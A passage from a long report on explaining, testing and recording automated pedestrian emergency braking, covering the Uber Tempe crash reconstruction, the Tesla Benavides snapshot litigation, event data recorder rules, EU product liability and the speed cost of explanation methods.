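
Priyadershi and colleagues also fitted a causal model to real data, using the 1,996 recorded drives on which they had tested NVIDIA's driving model under seven kinds of disturbance. Their software identified causal links by testing which quantities remained related after accounting for the others. It linked brightness changes, darkness and camera noise to changes in the planned path, but found no link for fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. Yet a simple comparison of clean and disturbed drives showed that all seven had an effect. A less strict statistical threshold added fog, but not the other three. An assessor who relied on the causal model would have left real triggering conditions out of the safety case.

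The method was worse at diagnosis. Using signals later in the chain, it identified the disturbance correctly in 30.4 percent of cases, slightly below the 30.8 percent achievable by always guessing the most common answer. In the case of the car approaching a stop signal, where the reasoning trace did not change, the causal model selected a later symptom instead of the altered brightness, and SHAP ranked brightness only eighth. Across similar cases, however, SHAP placed the true disturbance among its top five features 52.9 percent of the time, so a ranked list can still give an engineer useful possible causes to test.

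Priyadershi and colleagues call their comparison of clean and disturbed drives correlational evidence, which seems too modest. They imposed each disturbance themselves and compared the results with the same drives undisturbed. If nothing else changed, the comparison measures the effect of an intervention, the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. It shows that fog changed the path, but not the steps by which it did so.

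For a modular braking system, this may be most of what an assessor needs. SMIRK's code already shows what happens after a low score, so the unknown is how the scene affects the score. An engineer can test this by adding fog to thousands of images and recording how many scores fall below the threshold. D-RISE also works by intervention, covering parts of the image, but none of the six methods in the NVIDIA comparison was of this type.

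### Is testing enough?

If experiments can establish causes, a regulator might reasonably ask for more tests instead of explanations. Tests can apply to every design, including a single network that does everything, and they avoid the risk that a convincing but false explanation will reassure an assessor.

A few test runs can't rule out rare failures, though. A car that fails 45 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing five runs in a row. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A simulator can easily run that many, but only for situations that somebody has thought to include.

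Testing can show which groups of pedestrians a detector misses more often, without a heat map or causal model. Researchers can label the people in a set of images and count how many the detector misses. In 2019 Martim Brandao compared 24 leading pedestrian detectors and found that every one missed children more often than adults. In 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on labelled street images and found a gap in detection rates of about 20 percentage points between children and adults, and about 7.5 points between people with darker and lighter skin. Both studies tested research detectors, so the figures may not apply to cars on sale.

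In another study from 2019, Benjamin Wilson and colleagues found that detectors were less accurate for people with darker skin. Neither of two obvious explanations, the time of day and people being partly hidden, accounted for the difference. These measurements narrowed the search but did not identify the cause, so an engineer would still not know whether to change the training images, the camera or something else.

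SMIRK has the same problem with children. Beyond 80 m, it missed the child in 24 percent of images. This hardly affects its braking, because at 70 km/h it does not use the camera until a standing person is 78 m away, but the cause would matter in a faster car. Borg and colleagues attribute the misses to how few pixels a distant child takes up. This is plausible, but the training images also contained no children. The test cannot separate the two causes because it has no adults who look as small as the distant children. Even at 100 m, the farthest distance in the data, an adult looks taller than a 1.2 m child does at 80 m.

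An engineer could shrink one of the adult figures to the child's height and repeat the test. If the detector missed the small adult as often as it missed the child, a sharper camera would probably help. If it found the small adult, the training set would need more images of children. A heat map centred on the child would look much the same in both cases, so it could not show which change was needed.

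A regulator can set a maximum miss rate for children without waiting for an explanation of the misses, and leave the carmaker to find out how to meet it. FMVSS 127 sets no such limit. It uses a child mannequin in only one scenario, in daylight, so a car that regularly missed children at night could still pass. None of its tests varies the mannequin's skin tone. Adding tests with child mannequins at night and with mannequins of different skin tones would protect people more directly than requiring the carmaker to explain its detector.

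### Writing a requirement that someone can check

A regulator that did want explanations would have to specify what counts as a good one. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write and check explanation requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a truck driver-assistance feature that European rules require. RE, or requirements engineering, is the work of deciding and recording what a system must do.

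The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions, they tended to discuss familiar goals such as performance and safety, which are easier to measure. They did not know how to write testable requirements for explanations, so they later struggled to judge whether a system had met them. Those who checked compliance with the law found its terms ambiguous and saw a conflict between transparency and commercial secrecy. The findings are preliminary and come from one company, and no legal expert took part, which may have made the legal terms seem more ambiguous than they are.

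Two testers can check and agree on whether a system meets the requirement "The system shall not hit the mannequin at 60 km/h", but they can't do the same for "The system shall be explainable". A requirement based on intervention would be easier to check. For any group of pedestrians that the detector misses unusually often, a regulator could require the carmaker to name a cause and show that removing it restores detection in, say, nine out of ten images the engineers had not used to identify the cause. If the carmaker blamed reflective strips, for example, it would have to show that the detector found the same people once the strips were removed. An independent laboratory could repeat that test without access to the network's code, which would reduce the conflict with commercial secrecy.

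## What can investigators reconstruct after a pedestrian is hit?

Investigators cannot rerun a collision as a laboratory reruns an approval test, so they have to work out its cause from whatever evidence remains. The best-documented case is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted to drive itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates such crashes to find their causes and does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from data that Uber's software recorded.

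### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was approaching at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to drive along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

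Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. This happened repeatedly with Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
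| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
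| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Just after the classification changed, it had no record of her movement and usually predicted that she would stand still. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it also applied the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle. It therefore predicted that she would travel alongside the car, although she was walking towards the car's lane.

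At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it was worried about false alarms. The delay applied in situations that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very rapid increase in braking, and it gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

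When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

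The Volvo had its own pedestrian emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

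### When the car could still have stopped

The log gives speeds and times, so investigators can estimate how much each fault mattered. When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 8.5 m/s² immediately. The police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s².

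Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. By a rough calculation, if the company had removed only the one-second delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph. If the braking could also have built up four times as fast, as it could after Uber changed the software, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. These figures leave out the extra time a slower car would have given her to walk clear.

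The car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop within its original limits. At that time the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle moving along the next lane. The wrong prediction therefore did more harm than the delay, although the delay gets more attention in many accounts of the crash. An investigator can establish this with the log, a few written rules and school physics.

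Uber's system had separate stages for detection, classification, prediction and braking, and it recorded what each one passed on. NTSB investigators could therefore compare each recorded output with the rule that the next stage applied to it, so they did not need a heat map or any other post hoc explanation for their account of the crash.

### What the log did not explain

The log does not show why the system used lidar data to classify Herzberg as a "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and a "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. NTSB's report is not entirely clear about this either. One passage attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk. Another says the system could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross away from a crosswalk, which explains the wrong predicted path but not the wrong class.

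The bicycle at her side may have confused the classifier. An engineer could test this by deleting the bicycle from the recorded sensor data, running the classifier again and checking whether it output "pedestrian". D-RISE uses a similar test on camera images. Explanation methods would have been useful at this one step, where the readable record ended.

NTSB also depended on Uber for data about the crash. According to NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and later, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor recordings. A senior Uber employee and a Volvo adviser were in the working group. Investigators found that Uber's data matched the data stored by the Volvo's own control units, but the two sets overlapped only on the car's motion. The classifications came from Uber alone. They were embarrassing enough for the company that it is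 hard to see why anyone would have invented them, but investigators cannot count on a company's data being so unflattering in every case.

Recorded images can also mislead. In the video from the forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB staff who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see much farther than the video shows. Anyone who judged the operator from the video alone would have underestimated how long she had to react.

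### A snapshot that Tesla could not find

Cars sold to the public also store crash data, but outsiders can find it much harder to obtain. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

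After a crash, a Tesla of this kind saves data from its cameras and driving software in a file that Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company over the mobile network. Tesla can turn the file into an augmented video that shows the detected objects and planned path over the camera images. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Angulo and the dead woman's family asked for this data. From May 2023, Tesla produced camera video and some diagnostic logs, but maintained that it had never received a complete snapshot from this car.

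The car's own copy was nearly lost too. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the car marked its copy for deletion once Tesla's server had confirmed receipt, which was standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where an employee told him the data were corrupted. Tesla later acknowledged that somebody had powered up the Autopilot computer during this visit. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that this was risky because the computer might have updated its software and overwritten the snapshot.

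The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police in August 2024. That October, a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart examined a copy of the memory. He found the snapshot within minutes, and also found confirmation that Tesla had received it just after the crash. Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data, but did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld them or tried to destroy them. The plaintiffs had wanted her to decide the case, or at least the question of a defect, in their favour. She instead ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and testing the data.

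### What the snapshot could settle

A video made from the recovered data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 m) ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 m) ahead. The car's planned path ran through the place where the couple were standing. The plaintiffs also argued that other log data would prove the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet (107 m) away.

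At 62 mph these distances correspond to about 1.9, 1.3 and 3.9 seconds. With the brakes and delay assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, a car needs about 51 m to stop from that speed. If the Tesla had braked fully as soon as the pedestrian appeared in its data, it would still have reached the SUV at about 37 mph. It could have barely stopped in time if it had braked when the camera software detected the vehicle, and could have stopped easily if it had acted on the radar signal. But software that braked fully for every stationary radar echo would cause a lot of ghost braking.

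Both sides used the same video. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had not warned him that the road was ending. Both can be true. The snapshot recorded what the software detected and planned, but the jury had to decide what duty a carmaker has to a driver who isn't watching the road.

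McGee believed that the emergency braking had malfunctioned. According to the ruling quoted in CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion for Summary Judgement in Wrongful Death Suit* (2025), he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Both parties agreed that he could have avoided or softened the collision if he had done his part as the driver. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom let the claims about defective design and missing warnings go to trial but dismissed a claim that this particular car had a manufacturing defect.

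In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused more braking for "phantom threats". The trade-off is real, but it is a question about braking thresholds that Tesla could answer with test data.

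The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data and that he could not recover such a snapshot from a new car.

### What the law makes a car record

Tesla's snapshot held far more than the law requires. The compulsory content is that of an event data recorder, which engineers designed mainly to study how well airbags and seat belts protect the people inside the car. The main rules for passenger cars are:

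| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations | General Safety Regulation, with UN Regulation 160 | National standard GB 39732 |
| Must the car have a recorder? | No, but a recorder must meet the rule | Yes, all new cars since July 2024 | Yes, new models since 2022 |
| Time covered before the crash | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
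| Usual rate before the crash | 2 samples a second | 2 samples a second | 2 samples a second |
| Camera images, detections, confidence scores | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens the American recording to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. As adopted, the rule gave most carmakers until September 2027 to comply.

All three sets of rules cover speed, the accelerator, the brakes and the change in speed during the impact. The European rules also cover the state of safety systems, including whether emergency braking was active. Under the American rule, the brake signal shows whether somebody pressed the pedal, so automatic braking may appear only as a drop in speed while the brake is recorded as "off".

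Two samples a second are too few to reconstruct an emergency stop. At 50 km/h a car covers 7 m between samples, and the recorder would take only three or four samples during the 1.8-second stop. An investigator could see that the car had slowed, but could hardly tell whether it had begun braking 1.1 seconds before the impact, when it could still stop in time, or 0.8 seconds before.

A collision with a pedestrian may leave no recording. Recording usually starts when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. When a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a person weighing 75 kg at 50 km/h, the impact slows it by about 2 km/h. Full braking at the same moment slows it by another 5 km/h, so the total is still below the threshold. In Tempe, the Uber car was travelling at 39 mph just before the impact and 37 mph when the operator braked, and its airbags did not fire. The European rules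 partly close this gap by also requiring a recording when the car activates a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, but many cars have no such device. Ghost braking without a crash does not reach the threshold either, which is one reason an owner like the Sentra's has nothing to show the dealer.

The American rule requires the recorder to lock the data after an airbag has fired, but a later event may overwrite data from a milder one. A 2015 federal law gives ownership of the data to the car's owner or lessee, so others generally need consent or a court order to read them. EU law keeps the data anonymous and makes them available to national authorities for accident research, which is of little direct help to an injured pedestrian.

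### A black box for decisions

Automated driving has separate storage rules. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision, requires a log of when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The log must hold at least 2,500 time-stamped entries and is mainly meant to show whether the human or the system was driving. In Germany, the carmaker's system must keep the time and place of such changes of control for six months, or three years after an accident. China's own compulsory standard for these recorders has applied to new models since January 2026. With pedestrian emergency braking the human is always the driver, so a log of who was driving would not help investigators.

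In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a standard recorder for robots and other autonomous systems, modelled on the flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the machine's internal state and decisions, with the time of each. This record would be closer to what a braking investigation needs. Winfield and others published a draft standard for social robots in 2022, but no rule for emergency braking requires such a device.

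In a modular braking system, much of the proposed recording would take little storage. Suppose that the detector processes 30 images a second and that the recorder keeps the ten strongest candidates from each, including those below the threshold. Each candidate needs six numbers: four for the box, one for the class and one for the confidence score. At four bytes a number, 20 seconds would take up 144 kilobytes, less than an ordinary photograph. The weak candidates would let an investigator tell whether the detector gave the pedestrian a low score, such as 0.44, or produced no box at all.

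Twenty seconds of uncompressed colour video from a two-megapixel camera would fill about 3.6 gigabytes. Compression makes the file much smaller but alters fine detail, which can change a borderline score when someone reruns the detector on the compressed video. Continuous video of streets also raises privacy concerns, though a recorder that keeps only the last seconds before a collision or an automatic stop would limit them.

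### Running the scene again

If investigators have the raw sensor data, they can feed the recording back into the software and check that it reaches the same result, which engineers call replay. They can then change one factor, such as the pedestrian's clothing or the braking threshold, and see whether the car would have braked. This is an experiment that answers a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense. By contrast, the methods that Priyadershi and colleagues scored for incident investigation mostly analyse existing data.

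In the Tempe investigation, Uber simulated the crash with its software of September 2018. That version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time to prevent the collision. By then Uber had changed the software to keep the positions of reclassified objects, to allow for people who cross away from crosswalks and to brake without the delay. Because the simulation included all these changes, it cannot show which one was enough. Uber's engineers also knew this crash well when they rewrote the software, so preventing it in simulation is weak evidence that the software would brake in time for other pedestrians.

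Volvo simulated how its disabled emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car recognised her as soon as she came within 50 m, so the test left out the stage that had failed in Uber's car. The results are also hard to reconcile with the 28 mph that NTSB's report gives as the most Volvo's system could reduce the car's speed for a pedestrian. To get from about 43 mph to below 10, the car would have had to lose more than 33 mph.

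Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed track. It drove the same model of Volvo at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This is better evidence about detection than Volvo's simulation because real sensors had to detect a physical object. However, the dummy and track did not fully reproduce the pedestrian and road in the crash. An independent laboratory can also run such a test without the carmaker's data, so it may be the only option when a car has stored nothing useful.

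Exact replay demands much more:

- **The same software.** Investigators need the version that was running, including every learned number in the detector. An update like Nissan's replaces it, so the carmaker has to archive old versions.
- **The raw inputs.** The recording must include all the sensors, their calibration and the precise timing. A video made for human viewers is not enough.
- **The earlier state.** Because SMIRK keeps rejecting an object that has once looked unfamiliar, a replay that started after that image could brake when the real car had not.

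Even a complete recording stops matching the test once the simulated car does something the real car did not. If the real car drove on at 50 km/h and the simulated car brakes, the next recorded image comes from a place the simulated car has not yet reached. A replay can show when the software would have commanded the brakes. The investigator needs a simulator to generate new sensor data for everything after that, and, as with counterfactual images, its errors can change the result. The pedestrian might also have behaved differently in front of a car that was slowing down.

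A single replay can mislead when the braking decision was close, as it may have been for the Honda in AAA's night tests. Investigators should therefore repeat a borderline replay many times with tiny changes in timing and brightness. They could then report, for example, that the car would have braked in 70 of 100 runs, which would be less satisfying but more accurate than a yes or no.

### Who has to produce the evidence

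In the United States, a plaintiff obtains a carmaker's data through the ordinary exchange of evidence before trial. NTSB reports are of limited help because federal law bars them as evidence in claims for damages. The Benavides plaintiffs got the snapshot only because the police still had the computers five years later and a specialist knew where to look.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older cars stay under the 1985 directive, which requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The new directive keeps this requirement as its starting point, but it expressly treats software as a product and makes the proof easier in several ways.

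A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are reasonable. If it does, a carmaker could hardly comply by handing over a file of 7.5 million learned numbers. It might have to add a readable log or an explanation of the detection. The claimant's experts would need to check that this explanation was faithful, because the carmaker has an interest in what it shows.

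If the manufacturer does not disclose evidence as the court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When a system fails to react to a pedestrian, often neither of these last two conditions is met. UN Regulation 152 allows some collisions, and an outside observer cannot tell whether a system that did not react had malfunctioned or reached its stated limits.

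The directive also requires courts to presume a defect in a technically complex product, or the defect's link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to establish this difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a replay in which the braking system worked as it should.

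A driver's inattention would also matter less than in Florida. Under the directive, another person's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that person. A carmaker found liable for a pedestrian's injuries could therefore have to pay full compensation, even if a court considered the driver mainly to blame.

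The duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has, and the directive does not require cars to record anything. If a car kept no detections or scores, the claimant would have to rely on the presumption for complex products, and the carmaker would have no record of the event to use in rebutting it.

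## Does transparency make braking slower or less accurate?

A carmaker willing to record and explain everything might still worry that doing so would make braking slower or less accurate. At 50 km/h, the software has to command full braking 1.1 seconds before impact, so delaying the command to produce an explanation could cause a collision. A detector that is easy to understand might also miss more pedestrians than an opaque one.

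### A language model that can overrule the brakes

*Dual-AEB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency braking system for automated cars that has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part is a rule that projects other road users' positions and the car's planned path three seconds ahead, in 0.2-second steps. It decides to brake if the time to collision gets too short or the projected positions overlap. The decision is then put into a sentence, such as a prediction that the car will hit the black vehicle on the left in 1.2 seconds.

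The slow part is a language model that also processes images from the front camera. It describes the scene, then the objects that matter, and finally chooses between normal driving, an early warning and emergency braking. It can confirm or reverse the rule's decision. The rule's decision was wrong in half of the training examples, so that the model would not learn to confirm every decision.

Zhang and colleagues timed the full version and a short one that skips both descriptions. They used a data-centre processor and a Jetson Orin, a small computer of the kind that fits in a car:

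| Version | Data-centre processor | In-car computer | Distance covered at 50 km/h (in-car computer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.55 s | 11.44 s | 159 m |
| Full, optimised | 0.96 s | 4.86 s | 67 m |
| Short | 0.68 s | 3.87 s | 54 m |
| Short, optimised | 0.31 s | 1.21 s | 17 m |

If the car waited for the model to confirm the alarm before braking, the rule would have to raise the alarm 2.3 seconds before impact with the optimised short version and 6 seconds with the optimised full version. Few pedestrians who step into the road do so that long before impact.

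If the car instead braked at once and used the model to cancel false alarms, full braking would slow it from 50 to about 20 km/h before the short version produced a result. The full version would finish three seconds after the car had stopped, so it could explain ghost braking but not prevent it.

A detector alone is far quicker than the full version of Dual-AEB. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a system that watches an intersection with a large YOLO detector. On an Orin-family computer, each image takes about 24 milliseconds, including preparation and clean-up. A car at 50 km/h travels a third of a metre in that time. The full version of Dual-AEB takes about 200 times as long.

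A driving model can generate written reasons in under a second. Alpamayo-R1 produced its reasoning trace and planned path in about a tenth of a second on different hardware, although editing the trace had little effect on the path.

### What a heat map costs

Grad-CAM takes little extra computation because it adds only a short gradient calculation to the pass that the detector makes anyway. D-RISE has to run the detector again for each of its 5,000 masks. In tests by Petsiuk and colleagues on a data-centre graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. One run covers every detection in the image, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost a kilometre in 70 seconds.

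Researchers have found several ways to reduce the number of passes. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) presents D-CLOSE, which uses fewer masked images than D-RISE. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that gave competitive results with 492 passes. RISE, the method on which D-RISE is based, uses about 8,000. At the speed of the intersection detector, 492 passes would still take about ten seconds.

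The patch searches described earlier were more faithful than D-RISE but can be just as slow. A search that tries every remaining patch at every step needs at least 5,050 passes for 100 patches (100 + 99 + … + 1). PhaseWin's computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes skipping the full ranking when the user needs only a small set of patches that supports the result. Its method, TRACE, searches for such a set directly, and the computation required does not depend on the number of patches.

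Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that needs little computation, may be less dependable on newer networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image networks. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. On transformers that relate all parts of an image to one another, maps from Grad-CAM and its relatives were not very robust to small changes in the input. A carmaker that replaced its detector with a transformer would have to test its heat maps again.

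### Do readable models perform worse?

In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) say the industry generally accepts a trade-off between safety and explainability. Faults are easier to trace in a modular system, but errors can accumulate from one module to the next. A single network avoids this accumulation.

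Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretable models generally perform worse. Her best evidence comes from data in tables, where each column has a clear meaning. For example, a few rules about age and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and whose formula is secret. Rudin argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable, though she accepts that finding it may take more work. An interpretable model also helps analysts notice mistakes in their data, which can make the next version more accurate.

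Camera images are a harder case because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. Neither of the two prototype detectors described earlier, one from Feifel and colleagues and the other from *PIEDet*, lost accuracy. This supports Rudin's argument, but a large part of each network remained opaque.

BDD-OIA, a dataset of busy street scenes, allows a comparison with a stricter design. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced it along with a network that predicts both what the car can do and why. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, list the results of several later networks. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall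 (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Network | Action F1 | Reason F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.661 | 0.412 |
| Concept bottleneck with extra, unnamed concepts | 0.704 | 0.522 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues | 0.710 | 0.551 |

The concept bottleneck, which has to compute the action from named concepts alone, was the least accurate at choosing actions. Adding unnamed concepts that it learned on its own closed more than half of the gap between it and the network by Xu and colleagues. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the gap is not due to readability alone. Still, accuracy improved as the design became less readable, which is the trade-off Rudin doubts.

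Readable rules do not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) used a related dataset to test a system that applies explicit traffic rules to the output of an object-recognition network. The system chose actions more accurately than models trained to choose them directly from images. But even after training, the network recognised objects with only 37 percent accuracy, and deliberately adding more recognition errors made the system's choice of actions worse. SMIRK's rules also depend on the accuracy of its detector.

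### Learning the reason along with the action

Predicting reasons can even help a network choose actions. Xu and colleagues collected 22,924 five-second clips, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Online workers marked which of four actions were possible and which of 21 reasons applied. The network learned by reducing this sum:

total error = action error + λ × reason error

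The network's action F1 was 0.675 with λ at 0, when it ignored the reasons, and 0.734 with λ at 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on the reasons helps the network learn which objects matter, rather than having to learn this from the actions alone. F1 rose most for moving left, which had few examples, from 0.419 to 0.630. For stopping or slowing down, the action that matters for pedestrian braking, it rose only from 0.758 to 0.781.

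The 2026 network gained less from learning reasons. It feeds its action scores into the part that predicts reasons, so that the reason fits the decision. When Hosseini Azad and colleagues added reasons to the training, F1 on actions changed little, falling from 0.713 to 0.710 overall and rising from 0.698 to 0.707 when averaged across the four actions. Both networks produce reasons as extra outputs of a single pass, which adds very little time.

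But those reasons are often wrong. The score was 0.509 for naming a pedestrian as the reason and 0.487 for getting both the action and a matching reason right.

Some of these errors come from the cut-off. In one scene, the network scored a correct reason at 0.485 but didn't report it because the cut-off was 0.5. In *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification*, Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi (2026) choose separate thresholds for actions and reasons and report better F1 scores. Separate thresholds could also let a carmaker adjust when a message appears without changing when the car brakes.

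Other errors may come from the labels. According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), BDD-OIA labels pedestrians as a reason only if they caused the stop. In one image, people are crossing but the light is also red, and the pedestrian label is missing. A model would lose points for correctly reporting those people.

Correct actions do not show that a system's reasons are right either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a system with the rule "stop for a red light or a pedestrian". A network could learn to label every red light as a pedestrian, and the car would still stop every time and get a perfect score for its actions. But an investigator who relied on its log would wrongly conclude that it had stopped for a pedestrian.

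In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) added written scene descriptions to their network's image input. The network's action F1 rose from 0.738 with images alone to 0.762 with the descriptions and a further refinement step. But GPT-4V, a large language model, first had to describe each scene in three rounds of questions, which reintroduces the delay.

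### What the descriptions did for Dual-AEB

Descriptions also made Dual-AEB more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested its language model on dashcam videos of real accidents and added the written tasks one at a time:

| What the model writes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Scene | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Scene and objects | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| Scene, objects and decision | 72.9% | 73.8% |

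Most of the improvement in precision came from describing the objects. This comparison did not include the short version, which writes only the decision and takes 1.21 seconds. The 72.9 percent precision is for the version that takes 4.86 seconds, so it does not show that the short version is equally accurate.

The gain in accuracy may also come mostly from training the model on the descriptions, as it did for Xu and colleagues, rather than from generating them while driving. Engineers could test this by training the model on all three tasks and then having it output only the braking signal. If it stayed as accurate, the car could brake without waiting for the descriptions.

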